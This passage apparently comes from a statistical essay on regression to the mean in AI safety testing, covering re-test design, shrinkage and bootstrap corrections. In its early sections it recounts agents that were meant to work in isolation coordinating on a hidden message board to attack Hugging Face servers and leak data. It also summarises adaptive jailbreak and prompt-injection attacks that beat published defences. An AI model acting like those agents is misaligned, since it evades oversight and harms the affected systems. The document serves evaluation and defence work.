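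The ratio ρσ₂ / σ₁ is the share of the excess that should remain, so under the model of real change it equals R × (1 + β). In the invented incident example, where R is 0.5, every system's true rate would have to more than double in a quarter to meet Linden's condition. Growth of 60% kept the worst system's count from falling, but the average also rose, so the system's lead over the average still shrank. If R were 0.9, growth of just over 11% would meet the condition.

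True rates can grow like this when each failure makes others more likely. The Hugging Face incident is a well-documented example, largely because of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

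These counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and lacked data on a small part of the activity. But the growth is far too large for these limitations to matter here. An observer who saw 50 agents on the board and expected the number to regress would have been badly wrong, because every message gave other agents more to find and more reason to stay.

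If some groups of agents find such a board early and others don't, the gap between the groups should widen, as Linden's condition describes. METR's data can't be used to check the formula itself, because they cover only one outbreak and give no value for ρ.

The incident also shows that a brief lull can be misleading. Agents first left messages for one another in May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system they were using, which happened to erase their messages. Agents had a new message board by 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline lists the rebuild as complete. Anyone who checked just after the messages disappeared might have thought the rebuild had solved the problem.

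Activity on the new board dropped sharply late on 13 July because many of the agents' runs had ended the day before, leaving fewer agents to write. This drop wasn't regression to the mean either.

### Defences and models picked for a low failure rate

Selecting unusually low failure rates also selects errors, but these make a result look too good. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a defence against 100 attacks each, and every version lets through 5% of attacks in the long run. The best version will typically let through only one or two of its 100. If the team publishes that result, a re-test should give about 5%, even though the defence hasn't become weaker.

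Published defences have done much worse than that. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design for a particular defence and keep improving, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

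Chance explains very little of this rise. Nasr and colleagues also tested two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, against a benchmark's fixed set of attacks. Both still did well, with attack success rates as low as 1%, but an adaptive attack on the same benchmark succeeded more than 95% of the time. The more than 500 participants in a public contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, too many to attribute easily to a few lucky runs.

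A third defence, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against earlier attacks. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. RPO resembles a patch aimed at reported cases, in that its success against old attacks was a poor guide to how well it would stop new ones.

Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to defeat each defence, so their figures are selected for being high. That can't account for much of the rise either, because choosing the highest-scoring of a few equally weak attacks might add several points, but not 90. They also checked by hand that the attacks the judge counted as successful had actually worked.

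#### The dispute over Astra's scores

A low failure rate may also be the best result from several runs by the developer. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived versions of the Astra launch announcement from September 2026. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false statements on an internal OpenAI test, changed from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next day. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

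OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They said that rerunning tests under different conditions to get a better score, known as "benchmaxxing", is quick and helps marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by the changes, because test conditions often still change in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

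Reuel and Hardy also noticed that the system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, which makes OpenAI's explanation hard to assess. Chance could easily move a rate from 4.2% to 2% on a test with 200 items, but almost never on one with 5,000.

The two models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, and rose again together. A change in how OpenAI ran or scored the test would be a more natural explanation than two separate lucky results. OpenAI also restored the less flattering figure, and some of its other edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models. So the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI was keeping its luckiest runs.

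A milder form of selection is undisputed, because the announcement describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons. If a model were equally good at five settings and got 80% of 500 questions right on average, the best of its five scores would be about 2 points too high. The excess is smaller if one setting is clearly better than the rest, since that setting would usually score highest without luck.

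### Whether the average is the right target in security

Regression to the mean describes what should happen to a rate on average. Nasr and colleagues argue that security depends instead on how a defence holds up against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how it works and has ample computing power. In their view, a defence that fails against any adaptive attack isn't robust. For example, a thief who needs only one password can succeed even after 999 failed attempts.

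A high average resistance rate can look reassuring even though repeated attacks may still succeed. According to the Astra system card, Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks on a test of hidden malicious instructions, and Astra resisted 99.79%. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and a 19% chance against Astra. With 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would be 88%.

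There are also good arguments for using the average. Many harms, such as those from bad medical advice, add up across users, so the total depends on the average rate and the amount of use. Real attackers also have limited time and money. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of how hard each defence is to break, but a defence that makes an attack take a hundred times as much time or money will deter many attackers. They reply that a few days of computing time is no real barrier, which is persuasive for a well-funded attacker but less so for a casual one.

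The worst failure found is also a poor basis for comparison. Further testing can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a heavily tested model can look more dangerous than one that nobody has examined, and the record can't be used to tell whether a patch helped.

For many security decisions, a more useful measure is the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. OpenAI uses a version of this in one of its jailbreak tests, where a model passes only if it withstands all n attack attempts. This accounts for the attacker's persistence, but testers still estimate the rate from a finite sample. If somebody publishes the worst such rate out of 20 models, it should therefore regress toward the mean on retesting.

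When one success would be catastrophic, I would give the worst case more weight.

 A low estimated probability offers little comfort if the estimate is uncertain and nobody can reverse the damage.

### A low rate after the break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" because it is evidence that AI agents can carry out such an attack. Astra's later score of 0% doesn't undo what happened or weaken that evidence. At most, the score is evidence about how likely another attack is.

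Even before the attack, an average rate per agent would have been a poor guide to the danger. The 700 or so attackers were only a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, and they organised on a board that started with a single agent's request for help.

Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such a board. About 20 would be expected to do so. If a safeguard makes each agent 100 times less likely to start one, the expected number falls to 0.2, but there is still an 18% chance that at least one agent does. The other agents may then find that board.

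## How to design and report a re-test

In most published comparisons, the model, the judge or the prompts changed between the two measurements, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in failure rate was regression to the mean. A tester who plans the second measurement in advance can keep those things fixed. The main rule is that a case's reported failure rate must exclude the runs that led the tester to pick it.

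### Screening and re-testing in two stages

The design starts with a wide, cheap screening stage, followed by a more thorough re-test of a few cases:

1. Run every case in the reference population a few times, and record how many cases there were.
2. Write down the selection rule, if possible before seeing any results. An example is "every scenario that fails at least 5 of 20 runs".
3. Freeze the model version, the settings, the software around the model and the judge, ideally in the versions that the screening used.
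4. Decide how many new runs to make, then run all the selected cases again.
5. Report the failure rate from the new runs only.

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 scenarios with 20 runs each, and the true failure rates have a mean of 5% and an M of 20. About 27 scenarios should fail at least five times, and their average failure rate in the screening should be 29%. By the beta-binomial formula, they should fail only about 17% of fresh runs, so 17% is the rate to report.

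Pooling the two stages would reduce chance error but overstate the failure rate. These 27 scenarios were selected partly because their screening runs went badly, and a plain average of all the runs would include that bad luck. With 20 fresh runs per scenario, the pooled rate would be about 23%, and even with 80 it would be about 19%, which is still 2 points too high. Using the screening runs properly requires a statistical correction.

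Selection bias can also return after the re-test, when someone picks out the worst result. If all 27 scenarios had a true rate of 17%, the worst of them would still come out about 8 points too high in 80 fresh runs of each. A developer who wants to publish a figure for that scenario has to run it again. The same problem arises if testers repeat only the results they dislike, or stop as soon as the rate looks good.

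People find many failures without planned screening, for instance when a red-teamer comes across one by chance. In that case, the tester can treat everything up to the discovery as the screening stage, write down what made the case stand out, and then start the second stage.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, applies the same principle to prompts and settings. Testers should adjust these on one set of test items and report results from another. The network, whose members include the UK and the US, calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in bringing out a model's abilities. Following a protocol from the UK's AISI, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final result.

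The network describes those percentages as a rule of thumb, and they can leave too few prompts to estimate a failure rate precisely. If a developer has 100 prompts and holds out 20 to 30 of them, the estimate of a true 20% failure rate has a standard error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Writing more prompts would help more than changing the split.

It is hard to keep everything the same in both stages of testing. The International Network warns that two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so testers should record the provider as well as the version. A company may also withdraw the model used as the judge, and the test would then stop working. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a US fair-housing group and other civil society organisations, describes this risk in a test of racial bias in AI housing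 recommendations. Testers who have saved every response can at least have a new judge mark both stages.

Preregistration makes the plan harder to change later. The network defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, along with a draft report, before testers start work on the model. OpenAI similarly fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

### Same prompts, new prompts or ordinary use

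"Testing it again" can mean at least three things, and each gives a different rate.

| Re-test | Question it answers | Chance errors it averages out |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts again | How often do these prompts make the model fail? | Random outputs and random verdicts by the judge |
| New prompts of the same kind | How often does the model fail on this kind of request? | Random outputs and verdicts, and luck in the choice of prompts |
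| A random sample of real use | How often do users encounter the failure? | Random outputs and verdicts, and luck in which conversations enter the sample |

None of these re-tests averages out a judge's consistent mistakes. To find those mistakes, testers have to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of responses.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider one. In an example from ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for its score on similar questions.

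How likely a failure is to recur on the same prompt depends on the task. NIST compares two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%, one about small tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. Models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. A failure on a table question is therefore more likely to recur than a failure on a fallacy question when somebody repeats the exact question.

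Suppose a tester has 200 runs to measure a failure rate of about 20%, and M is 1, as it often is for benchmark questions. Running 200 new prompts once each gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Running 20 new prompts ten times each gives 6.6 points, because repeating a prompt doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 20 prompts were chosen.

Running each prompt only once, however, can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out. Developers can target a fix only if the same few tasks keep failing. The Princeton researchers run each task five times. With 40 prompts and five runs each, the standard error in the example would be 4.9 points, which may be acceptable in exchange for knowing which prompts fail consistently.

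New prompts also need a selection rule. If somebody writes variations on a failed prompt and keeps the ones that fail, the re-test has the same bias as the original. It is better to describe the kind of request in writing and have somebody who hasn't seen the results write new examples that differ in content as well as wording. Rewording is worth testing separately, because the Princeton researchers found that agents often cope with server faults but fail when the same instruction is phrased differently.

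A random sample of real use has to be much larger, because most conversations give the model no occasion to fail. OpenAI estimated a 0.056% failure rate for GPT-5.5 on harassment. At that rate, a tester would need about 18,000 turns to expect ten failures. Zero failures in 3,000 turns would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.1%.

### The old model as a control

Suppose the developer then patches the model and wants to know whether the patch worked. The table continues the invented example with the average rates to expect.

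| Scenarios | Old model, screening | Old model, fresh runs | Patched model, fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 selected | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| 973 others | 4.3% | 4.7% | 5.2% |

The old model's failure rate falls from 29% to 17% on fresh runs, a drop of 12 points without the patch. The patched model's rate is 13%, so the patch accounts for only 4 of the 16 points in a before-and-after comparison.

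Re-testing the unselected scenarios checks for side effects. Their failure rate rises slightly on fresh runs of the old model, because low failure rates regress upwards, and then rises by another half a percentage point with the patch. Because these scenarios far outnumber the selected ones, the failure rate across all 1,000 increases from 5.0% to 5.4%. A developer who re-tested only the selected scenarios would have called the patch a success.

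A half-point difference takes many runs to detect. With 20 fresh runs of each model on each of the 973 scenarios, its standard error would be about 0.2 points.

The developer should alternate runs of the two models over the same period, so that server problems affect both, and hide from the judge which model produced each response. Even then, the judge may make more mistakes on one model than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. A patch that changes how a model refuses could cause similar errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each jailbreak.

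A developer that adds a safeguard to only some of its deployed systems can use other controls. It could randomly choose half of the worst systems to receive the safeguard first, with the other half serving as a control group. Chen and colleagues also suggest comparing cases just above and just below the selection threshold.

If the 1,000 scenarios were separate systems, those with four failures in the screening should fail 12.5% of fresh runs, and those with five should fail 15%. Suppose only systems with five or more failures get the safeguard, and those with exactly five then fail 8% of fresh runs. That is below the rate for systems with four failures, which regression to the mean doesn't explain. The comparison's weakness is its small sample, here about 32 systems with four failures and 15 with five.

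### How many runs a re-test needs

A re-test has to be large enough to detect the improvement that is left after regression. Linden provides a sample-size formula for studies that enrol people above a threshold and have no control group. Most such studies test whether the average change differs from zero. Linden instead tests whether it differs from the fall that regression predicts. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the formula is:

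number of cases = 7.85 × s² / (total fall − fall from regression)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual changes among the selected cases. The total fall is the fall the researchers expect with the treatment, and the fall from regression comes from the threshold formula.

In one of Linden's examples, the researchers expect a total fall of 15 points, of which regression accounts for 6.1. They need 7 cases, whereas a calculation that ignored regression would give 3. In the earlier example, regression accounts for nearly 7.8 of the 8 points, and they need 8,661 cases instead of 9.

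The same test can detect harm. If regression alone predicts a fall of nearly 7.8 points and the researchers expect a fall of only 5 with the treatment, the treatment would be making the improvement smaller, and 69 cases would be enough to detect that. A failure rate that falls after a patch may likewise be evidence against the patch if it falls by less than regression predicts.

Linden derived the formula for continuous scores with a roughly normal distribution, and recommends checking it by simulation when it gives fewer than about 16 cases. It doesn't apply directly to counts of failures. But the underlying idea carries over to the usual formula for comparing two failure rates, p₁ and p₂:

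runs per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A developer who plans for a fall from 29% to 13% would calculate that 98 runs per model are enough. Detecting the patch's actual effect, a fall from 17% to 13%, takes about 1,250 runs per model, or 46 for each of the 27 scenarios. To show that the patch also works on new scenarios of the same kind, the developer would need more scenarios as well as more runs.

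If the old model is no longer available, the developer can test the patched model alone against the expected 17%. That would take only about 650 runs, but the conclusion depends on the value of M being right. If M were 40 instead of 20, the old model's expected rate on fresh runs would be about 13%, and the patch would have achieved nothing. Linden's method also treats its inputs as known, and Linden doesn't offer it as a substitute for a control group. Developers therefore have good reason to keep old models available for re-testing.

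### What to disclose

To judge whether a published failure rate is likely to fall, readers need to know:

- how many cases the testers screened
- the selection rule
- the number of runs per case, with screening and fresh runs listed separately
- the attempt budget
- the judge, including its version and instructions
- the date of the test and the version of the model.

A report can fit most of this into a short paragraph. For the invented example, it might read:

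> From 4 to 8 May, testers screened 1,000 scenarios with 20 runs each and selected all 27 that failed at least five times. They then ran each of these scenarios 80 more times, and 17% of the new runs failed (95% confidence interval 15% to 19%). The testers used version 2.3 of the model at its default settings and allowed one attempt per run. Version 1.1 of the judge marked every run, using the instructions in the appendix.

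Current guidance covers some of these items much better than others. The table compares the International Network's recommendations with those in the Canadian post.

| Item | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases screened | Only the settings that testers tried and discarded | Not listed |
| Selection rule | Only how testers divided items between tuning and the final test | Not listed |
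| Runs per case | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Attempt budget | Partly, through the scoring method and a record of jailbreak attempts | Partly, through whether the test represents one attempt or many |
| Judge | Full logs and a check against human verdicts | Instructions, version and extent of human checks |
| Date and version | Model version, provider, code version and timestamps | Model version and settings, and when the dataset was created |

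The two items with the weakest coverage are the ones readers most need to estimate regression. The International Network's guidance also excludes red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. The Network says many of its practices apply to agents too, but leaves the particular problems of testing agents to other documents. Its recommendations are therefore most detailed for ordinary tests of ability, while many alarming failure rates come from the areas it leaves out.

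In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comment on separate draft guidance for automated tests. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft includes the number of trials per item among the settings to consider, and encourages testers to report results for individual items, release transcripts and qualify their claims. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and want reports to include how much the results for each task vary between runs.

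Reporting results for each item is especially useful for jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A rate usually can't be corrected later unless the original team kept very detailed records. A table of attempts and successes for each request would let other researchers recalculate the rate for fewer attempts per request.

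Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details private. ISED advises them not to publish jailbreak methods that would help attackers, and to hold back some test data so that developers can't train later models on it. Holding back data also protects future re-tests. But neither concern applies to the number of cases screened or the selection rule. A team can disclose that its attack was the best of 36 versions without revealing how any of them works.

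## How to adjust a figure that has not been re-tested

Fresh runs are the best way to correct a selected failure rate, but nobody can do them if the developer has withdrawn the model, and outside readers may have only the published figure. Several methods instead estimate how much of the figure is due to luck, and they can give very different answers for the same data.

Suppose testers screen 40 scenarios with 25 runs each, and the failure rates average 8%. The worst scenario fails in 10 of its 25 runs, or 40%. The testers want to know how often it would fail in new runs, but they can't run it again.

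### Splitting the runs already made

The testers can set aside half of each scenario's runs at random, use the other half to pick the worst scenario, and report how often it failed in the runs they set aside. Those runs played no part in the choice, so the rate is unbiased, but it is imprecise. With 12 runs for the choice and 13 for the estimate, the estimate for a scenario with a true failure rate of 25% would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. The choice is also less reliable because it uses only half the runs. Geneticists looking for variants linked to a disease face the same problem, and *Illustrating, Quantifying, and Correcting for Bias in Post-hoc Analysis* notes that splitting a sample reduces their power to detect any.

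Testers have to split the runs before they choose a scenario. If they have already chosen one because it failed 10 of 25 runs, splitting those 25 runs gives an average failure rate of 40% in each half, which does not correct the figure. They would have to go back to all 40 scenarios and choose again using half the runs from each, which may well lead them to a different scenario.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use repeated splits to evaluate models whose developers have searched for the best prompt. Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has ended:

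1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search kept, and take questions that the search didn't use.
2. Split these questions at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on one half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Use those weights to average the prompts' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat this for ten splits and average the results.

To get a confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each question contributed to the result and randomly reweights those contributions 2,000 times. This allows for luck in both the weights and the final scores without repeating the search.

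The experiments covered 176 combinations of 11 open models, two subjects (maths and law), two search methods and four search budgets. The winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The winning prompt's score correctly showed whether searching had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 combinations, and SIREN's did in 167.

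Those results make the winner's curse look larger than it was. The reference value is for a user who picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, with slightly better odds for prompts that scored well. At the setting Zhang and colleagues chose, a prompt that scores 40% is only 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 30%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a winning prompt may really be better than average.

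When each method was instead compared with how its own selection rule would perform on fresh data, the winner's score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. Both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. For jailbreaks, the winner's rule is usually the relevant one, because an attacker will use the best prompt available.

SIREN's guarantees also cover only what happens after the search has produced a shortlist, so they don't apply to a red-teamer who keeps inventing new attacks in response to the latest results.

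### Shrinkage towards a reference population

Shrinkage moves a measured value towards the average of its reference population, and moves it further when the measurement is less reliable. The beta-binomial formula for expected re-test rates applies shrinkage to failure rates, and Hauer's road-safety method applies it to counts. The beta-binomial formula uses the measured rate, the number of runs n, the population mean m, and a parameter M, which is larger when the true rates in the population are more alike.

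The testers can estimate M from the spread of the 40 measured rates. If V is the variance of those rates, then:

M = (n − 1) / (V/C − 1) − 1, where C = m(1 − m) / n

C is the variance that chance alone would produce if every scenario had the same true rate. Here it corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, V is twice C and M is 23. The expected re-test rate for the worst scenario is then:

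8% + [25 / (25 + 23)] × (40% − 8%) = 24.7%

This estimate is rough. Under the model, there is a 95% chance that the scenario's true rate lies between about 14% and 38%. M is also uncertain, because 40 scenarios are a small sample. V could easily have been 1.5 times C, which would make M 47 and the expected re-test rate 19%, or 2.5 times C, which would make M 15 and the expected rate 28%.

Similar scenarios reduce the effective sample size further. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by meaning and assumes that all prompts in a group share one success rate. If the 40 scenarios were 10 ideas in four wordings each, the estimate of M would rest on closer to 10 cases than 40.

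Some AI evaluations already use shrinkage. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a system that stops testing a prompt early if the model behaves consistently on it, then uses shrinkage, under the name "partial pooling", to combine results from prompts with different numbers of runs.

But a Bayesian method doesn't necessarily correct for selection. The model in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to assuming a population with a mean of 50% and an M of 2. The model would raise the estimated failure rate for the worst of the 40 scenarios from 40% to 41%.

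### Why the right prior needs no further correction

It may seem that the testers should lower the 25% further because the scenario was the worst of 40. They shouldn't, provided that the prior is right. The prior is the distribution of true rates in the reference population, here a beta distribution with a mean of 8% and an M of 23. By Bayes' rule:

P(true rate | results, selected) = P(true rate | results) × P(selected | true rate, results) / P(selected | results)

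The testers picked the scenario from the results alone, so once the results are given, the true rate has no effect on the probability of selection, and the last two terms cancel. The average true rate among all scenarios in this population that fail 10 of 25 runs is 24.7%, whether the testers picked them for being the worst or at random.

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) accordingly describes the Bayesian average as immune to selection bias. García Rasines, in *Notes. Week 5*, calls this the traditional view but warns that it isn't so clear-cut. The argument can fail if the results are incomplete. If the testers had run the scenario in three batches of 25 and entered only the worst batch, the formula would leave out 50 runs that probably went better.

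The argument also fails if the prior describes the wrong population. The table shows what the same formula gives for the same 10 failures in 25 runs, using invented values for four populations.

| Reference population | Mean failure rate | M | Expected re-test rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 screened scenarios | 8% | 23 | 25% |
| Ordinary tasks | 1% | 23 | 21% |
| Variations on a single task | 8% | 50 | 19% |
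| Scenarios designed to make models fail | 30% | 10 | 37% |

The difference between 19% and 37% comes entirely from the choice of population. The 40 screened scenarios are the natural choice because the testers picked the worst case from among them. But if they had written the worst-case scenario to exploit a known weakness and the other 39 to cover routine work, it would belong in the last row. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) discusses this kind of problem under the heading of "relevance".

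Efron's paper also examines a way to avoid assuming a shape for the prior. For a measurement z whose error is normally distributed with a variance of 1, Tweedie's formula is:

expected true value = z + d/dz log f(z)

Here f(z) is the density of the measured values across all cases. Among high values, f falls as z rises, so the second term is negative and the formula lowers those values. If the true values are normally distributed, the formula gives ordinary shrinkage.

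The formula needs an accurate slope at the extreme end of the distribution, where there are the fewest cases. Genetic studies can estimate that slope from a million variants, but 40 scenarios are far too few. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) reports that even in genetics, other corrections can do better for the largest effects.

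### Allowing for a threshold

Sometimes a report lists only the cases that passed a threshold and gives no information about the rest. If the threshold was at least 8 failures in 25 runs, an analyst can look for the true rate p that makes the observed count x most likely, given that a lower count would never have appeared:

likelihood of p = P(x failures | p) / P(at least 8 failures | p)

| Failures in 25 runs | Measured rate | Most likely true rate |
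|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 0% |
| 9 | 36% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |

An estimate of 0% is absurd for a scenario that failed eight times. The method gives it because a scenario with a tiny true rate would hardly ever reach the threshold of 8 failures, but if it did, it would almost certainly have exactly 8, so a count of exactly 8 best fits a true rate near zero. The method is also very sensitive to the threshold. Ten failures give an estimate of 35% here but would give 0% if the threshold were 10, and readers often have to guess what the threshold was.

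Forde and colleagues describe a compromise that averages the most likely value with the mean of the likelihood curve. In this example, it raises the estimate for 8 failures from 0% to about 8% and leaves the estimate for 10 failures at about 35%. But threshold methods tended to perform poorly in their tests on simulated and real genetic data, while the other methods differed much less from one another. A threshold method corrects each case separately, so it can't account for the bias that comes from ranking many cases. Shrinkage is therefore the better choice for the worst of 40 scenarios, since that scenario was identified by ranking.

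### Bootstrap correction of a ranked list

Xu and colleagues estimate the luck in a leaderboard by repeatedly rebuilding the leaderboard from its own data. They call the method an m-out-of-N bootstrap, where m is a number of tasks and not a mean failure rate. It starts from a table with a row for each of the N tasks and a column for each model:

1. Draw m rows at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than N.
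2. Rank the models on those rows alone.
3. Record how far the winner's score on those rows exceeds its score on the full table.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because small samples contain more luck than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the leader's score.

The same steps give an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, m was 268 and the number of draws was 5,000.

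An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 rows each time and treat the leader's whole advantage as real, even though some of it is luck. The leader would then win too often, and the estimated excess would be too small. With fewer rows, close rivals change places more often. Drawing complete rows ensures that all the models in a draw are scored on the same tasks, as they were on the real leaderboard.

The correction lowers the score of the two SWE-bench Verified leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The adjustment to the top score exceeds 1 point in seven of the 14 benchmarks. The largest adjustment is for a LiveBench test of following instructions, which has only 50 tasks. Its top score drops from 86.8% to 82.9%. The ranking is often uncertain too. Each of the SWE-bench Verified leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26%.

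When Xu and colleagues checked the correction on held-back halves of the tasks, it removed most of the average error in the top score, but some individual errors were still large. After correction, the top score on the LiveBench test was still 3.2 points too high, and the top score on a 50-task test of airline customer service was 1.6 points too low.

They also simulated 100 versions of SWE-bench Verified in which they knew every model's true score, and compared several corrections. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the top-ranked model. The last column is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and random error.

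| Correction | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |
| Beta-binomial shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |

Repeated splitting removed almost all the bias, but its adjustments varied more between simulations than the m-out-of-N bootstrap's did, so its total error was higher.

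Shrinkage probably did poorly because of its prior, so the result may not contradict the argument that a Bayesian estimate needs no further correction. The method fitted one beta distribution to all 173 models. Their scores differ so widely that the formula subtracted only 0.3 points from the leader's score, as if nearly all of its advantage were real. But the leader was really competing with a small group of nearly equal models at the top, which a single beta distribution describes badly. The method also ignored that the models shared the same tasks. In *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013), empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the prior from the data, did slightly better than a different bootstrap where both were usable.

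The m-out-of-N bootstrap has its own weaknesses. If the leader is far ahead, the method can subtract luck that was never there. In a simulated contest between two models with true scores 10 points apart, luck added less than 0.01 points to the winner's score, but the average correction was 0.18. The analyst also has to choose m. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment was 1.1 points with 268 tasks per draw and 1.9 points with 12. (The published 0.9 is an average over the two places that the tied leaders share.)

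#### Using it for failure rates

To correct failure rates, an analyst would enter 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, rank the highest failure rate first, and subtract the adjustment from the worst model's rate. For jailbreaks, each row would be a harmful request and each column an attack. The columns would also need to include attacks the team tried and discarded.

The bootstrap can mislead when failures are rare. If a model never fails in 50 tasks, it never fails in any draw from those tasks, so the bootstrap gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The theory behind the method also assumes a large number of rows. The 40-scenario example would have only 25 rows, one per run, so I would use shrinkage there.

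The method assumes that tasks are independent, but red-team prompts are often variations on a few themes. When Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks in a telecom customer-service test by their three types of issue, the adjustment rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but the increase suggests that the adjustment may be too small when prompts are related. The method also leaves out variation from generating new responses or running the judge again.

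### The case against automatic correction

Fontanari and Santos argue in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* that some corrections do more harm than good. They consider studies of whether subjects with higher starting values change more. Researchers often plot each subject's change against the starting value and fit a line. If the treatment's effect doesn't depend on the starting value, chance error gives the line an expected slope of R − 1, where R is the reliability of the starting value. For blood pressure, R is about 0.69, so the expected slope is about −0.31.

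A popular correction by Berry and colleagues adds 1 − ρ to the slope, where ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. Fontanari and Santos show that it is biased unless the treatment changes everyone by the same amount. The correction can produce an apparent effect where none exists or hide a real one. As measurement error grows, the corrected slope approaches zero, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the treatment works equally well for everyone.

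An older correction by Blomqvist is unbiased, but it requires knowing R:

corrected slope = (measured slope + 1 − R) / R

Dividing by R magnifies the chance error. In simulated samples of 100 people, the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one, so it was often further from the true slope. In data on chromosome ends in 111 birds, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 1.08 after the correction and from 0.52 to 1.04 without it. Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and checking whether its confidence interval includes the value that regression to the mean predicts.

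Their result is about slopes, so it doesn't show that shrinking a single selected failure rate makes that rate less accurate. Blomqvist's correction divides by the reliability, but shrinkage multiplies by it, which reduces chance error instead of magnifying it.

Their advice does apply to a developer who patches a model and claims that the patch helped most where the model was worst. With 25 runs per scenario and an M of 23, R is 0.52, so a plot of the change in failure rate against the original rate should have a slope of about −0.48 even if the patch did nothing.

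Adjusting a failure rate for regression to the mean also requires a measure of its reliability. AI testers can usually get one by running the unpatched model again.

### When nobody knows how many cases the testers screened

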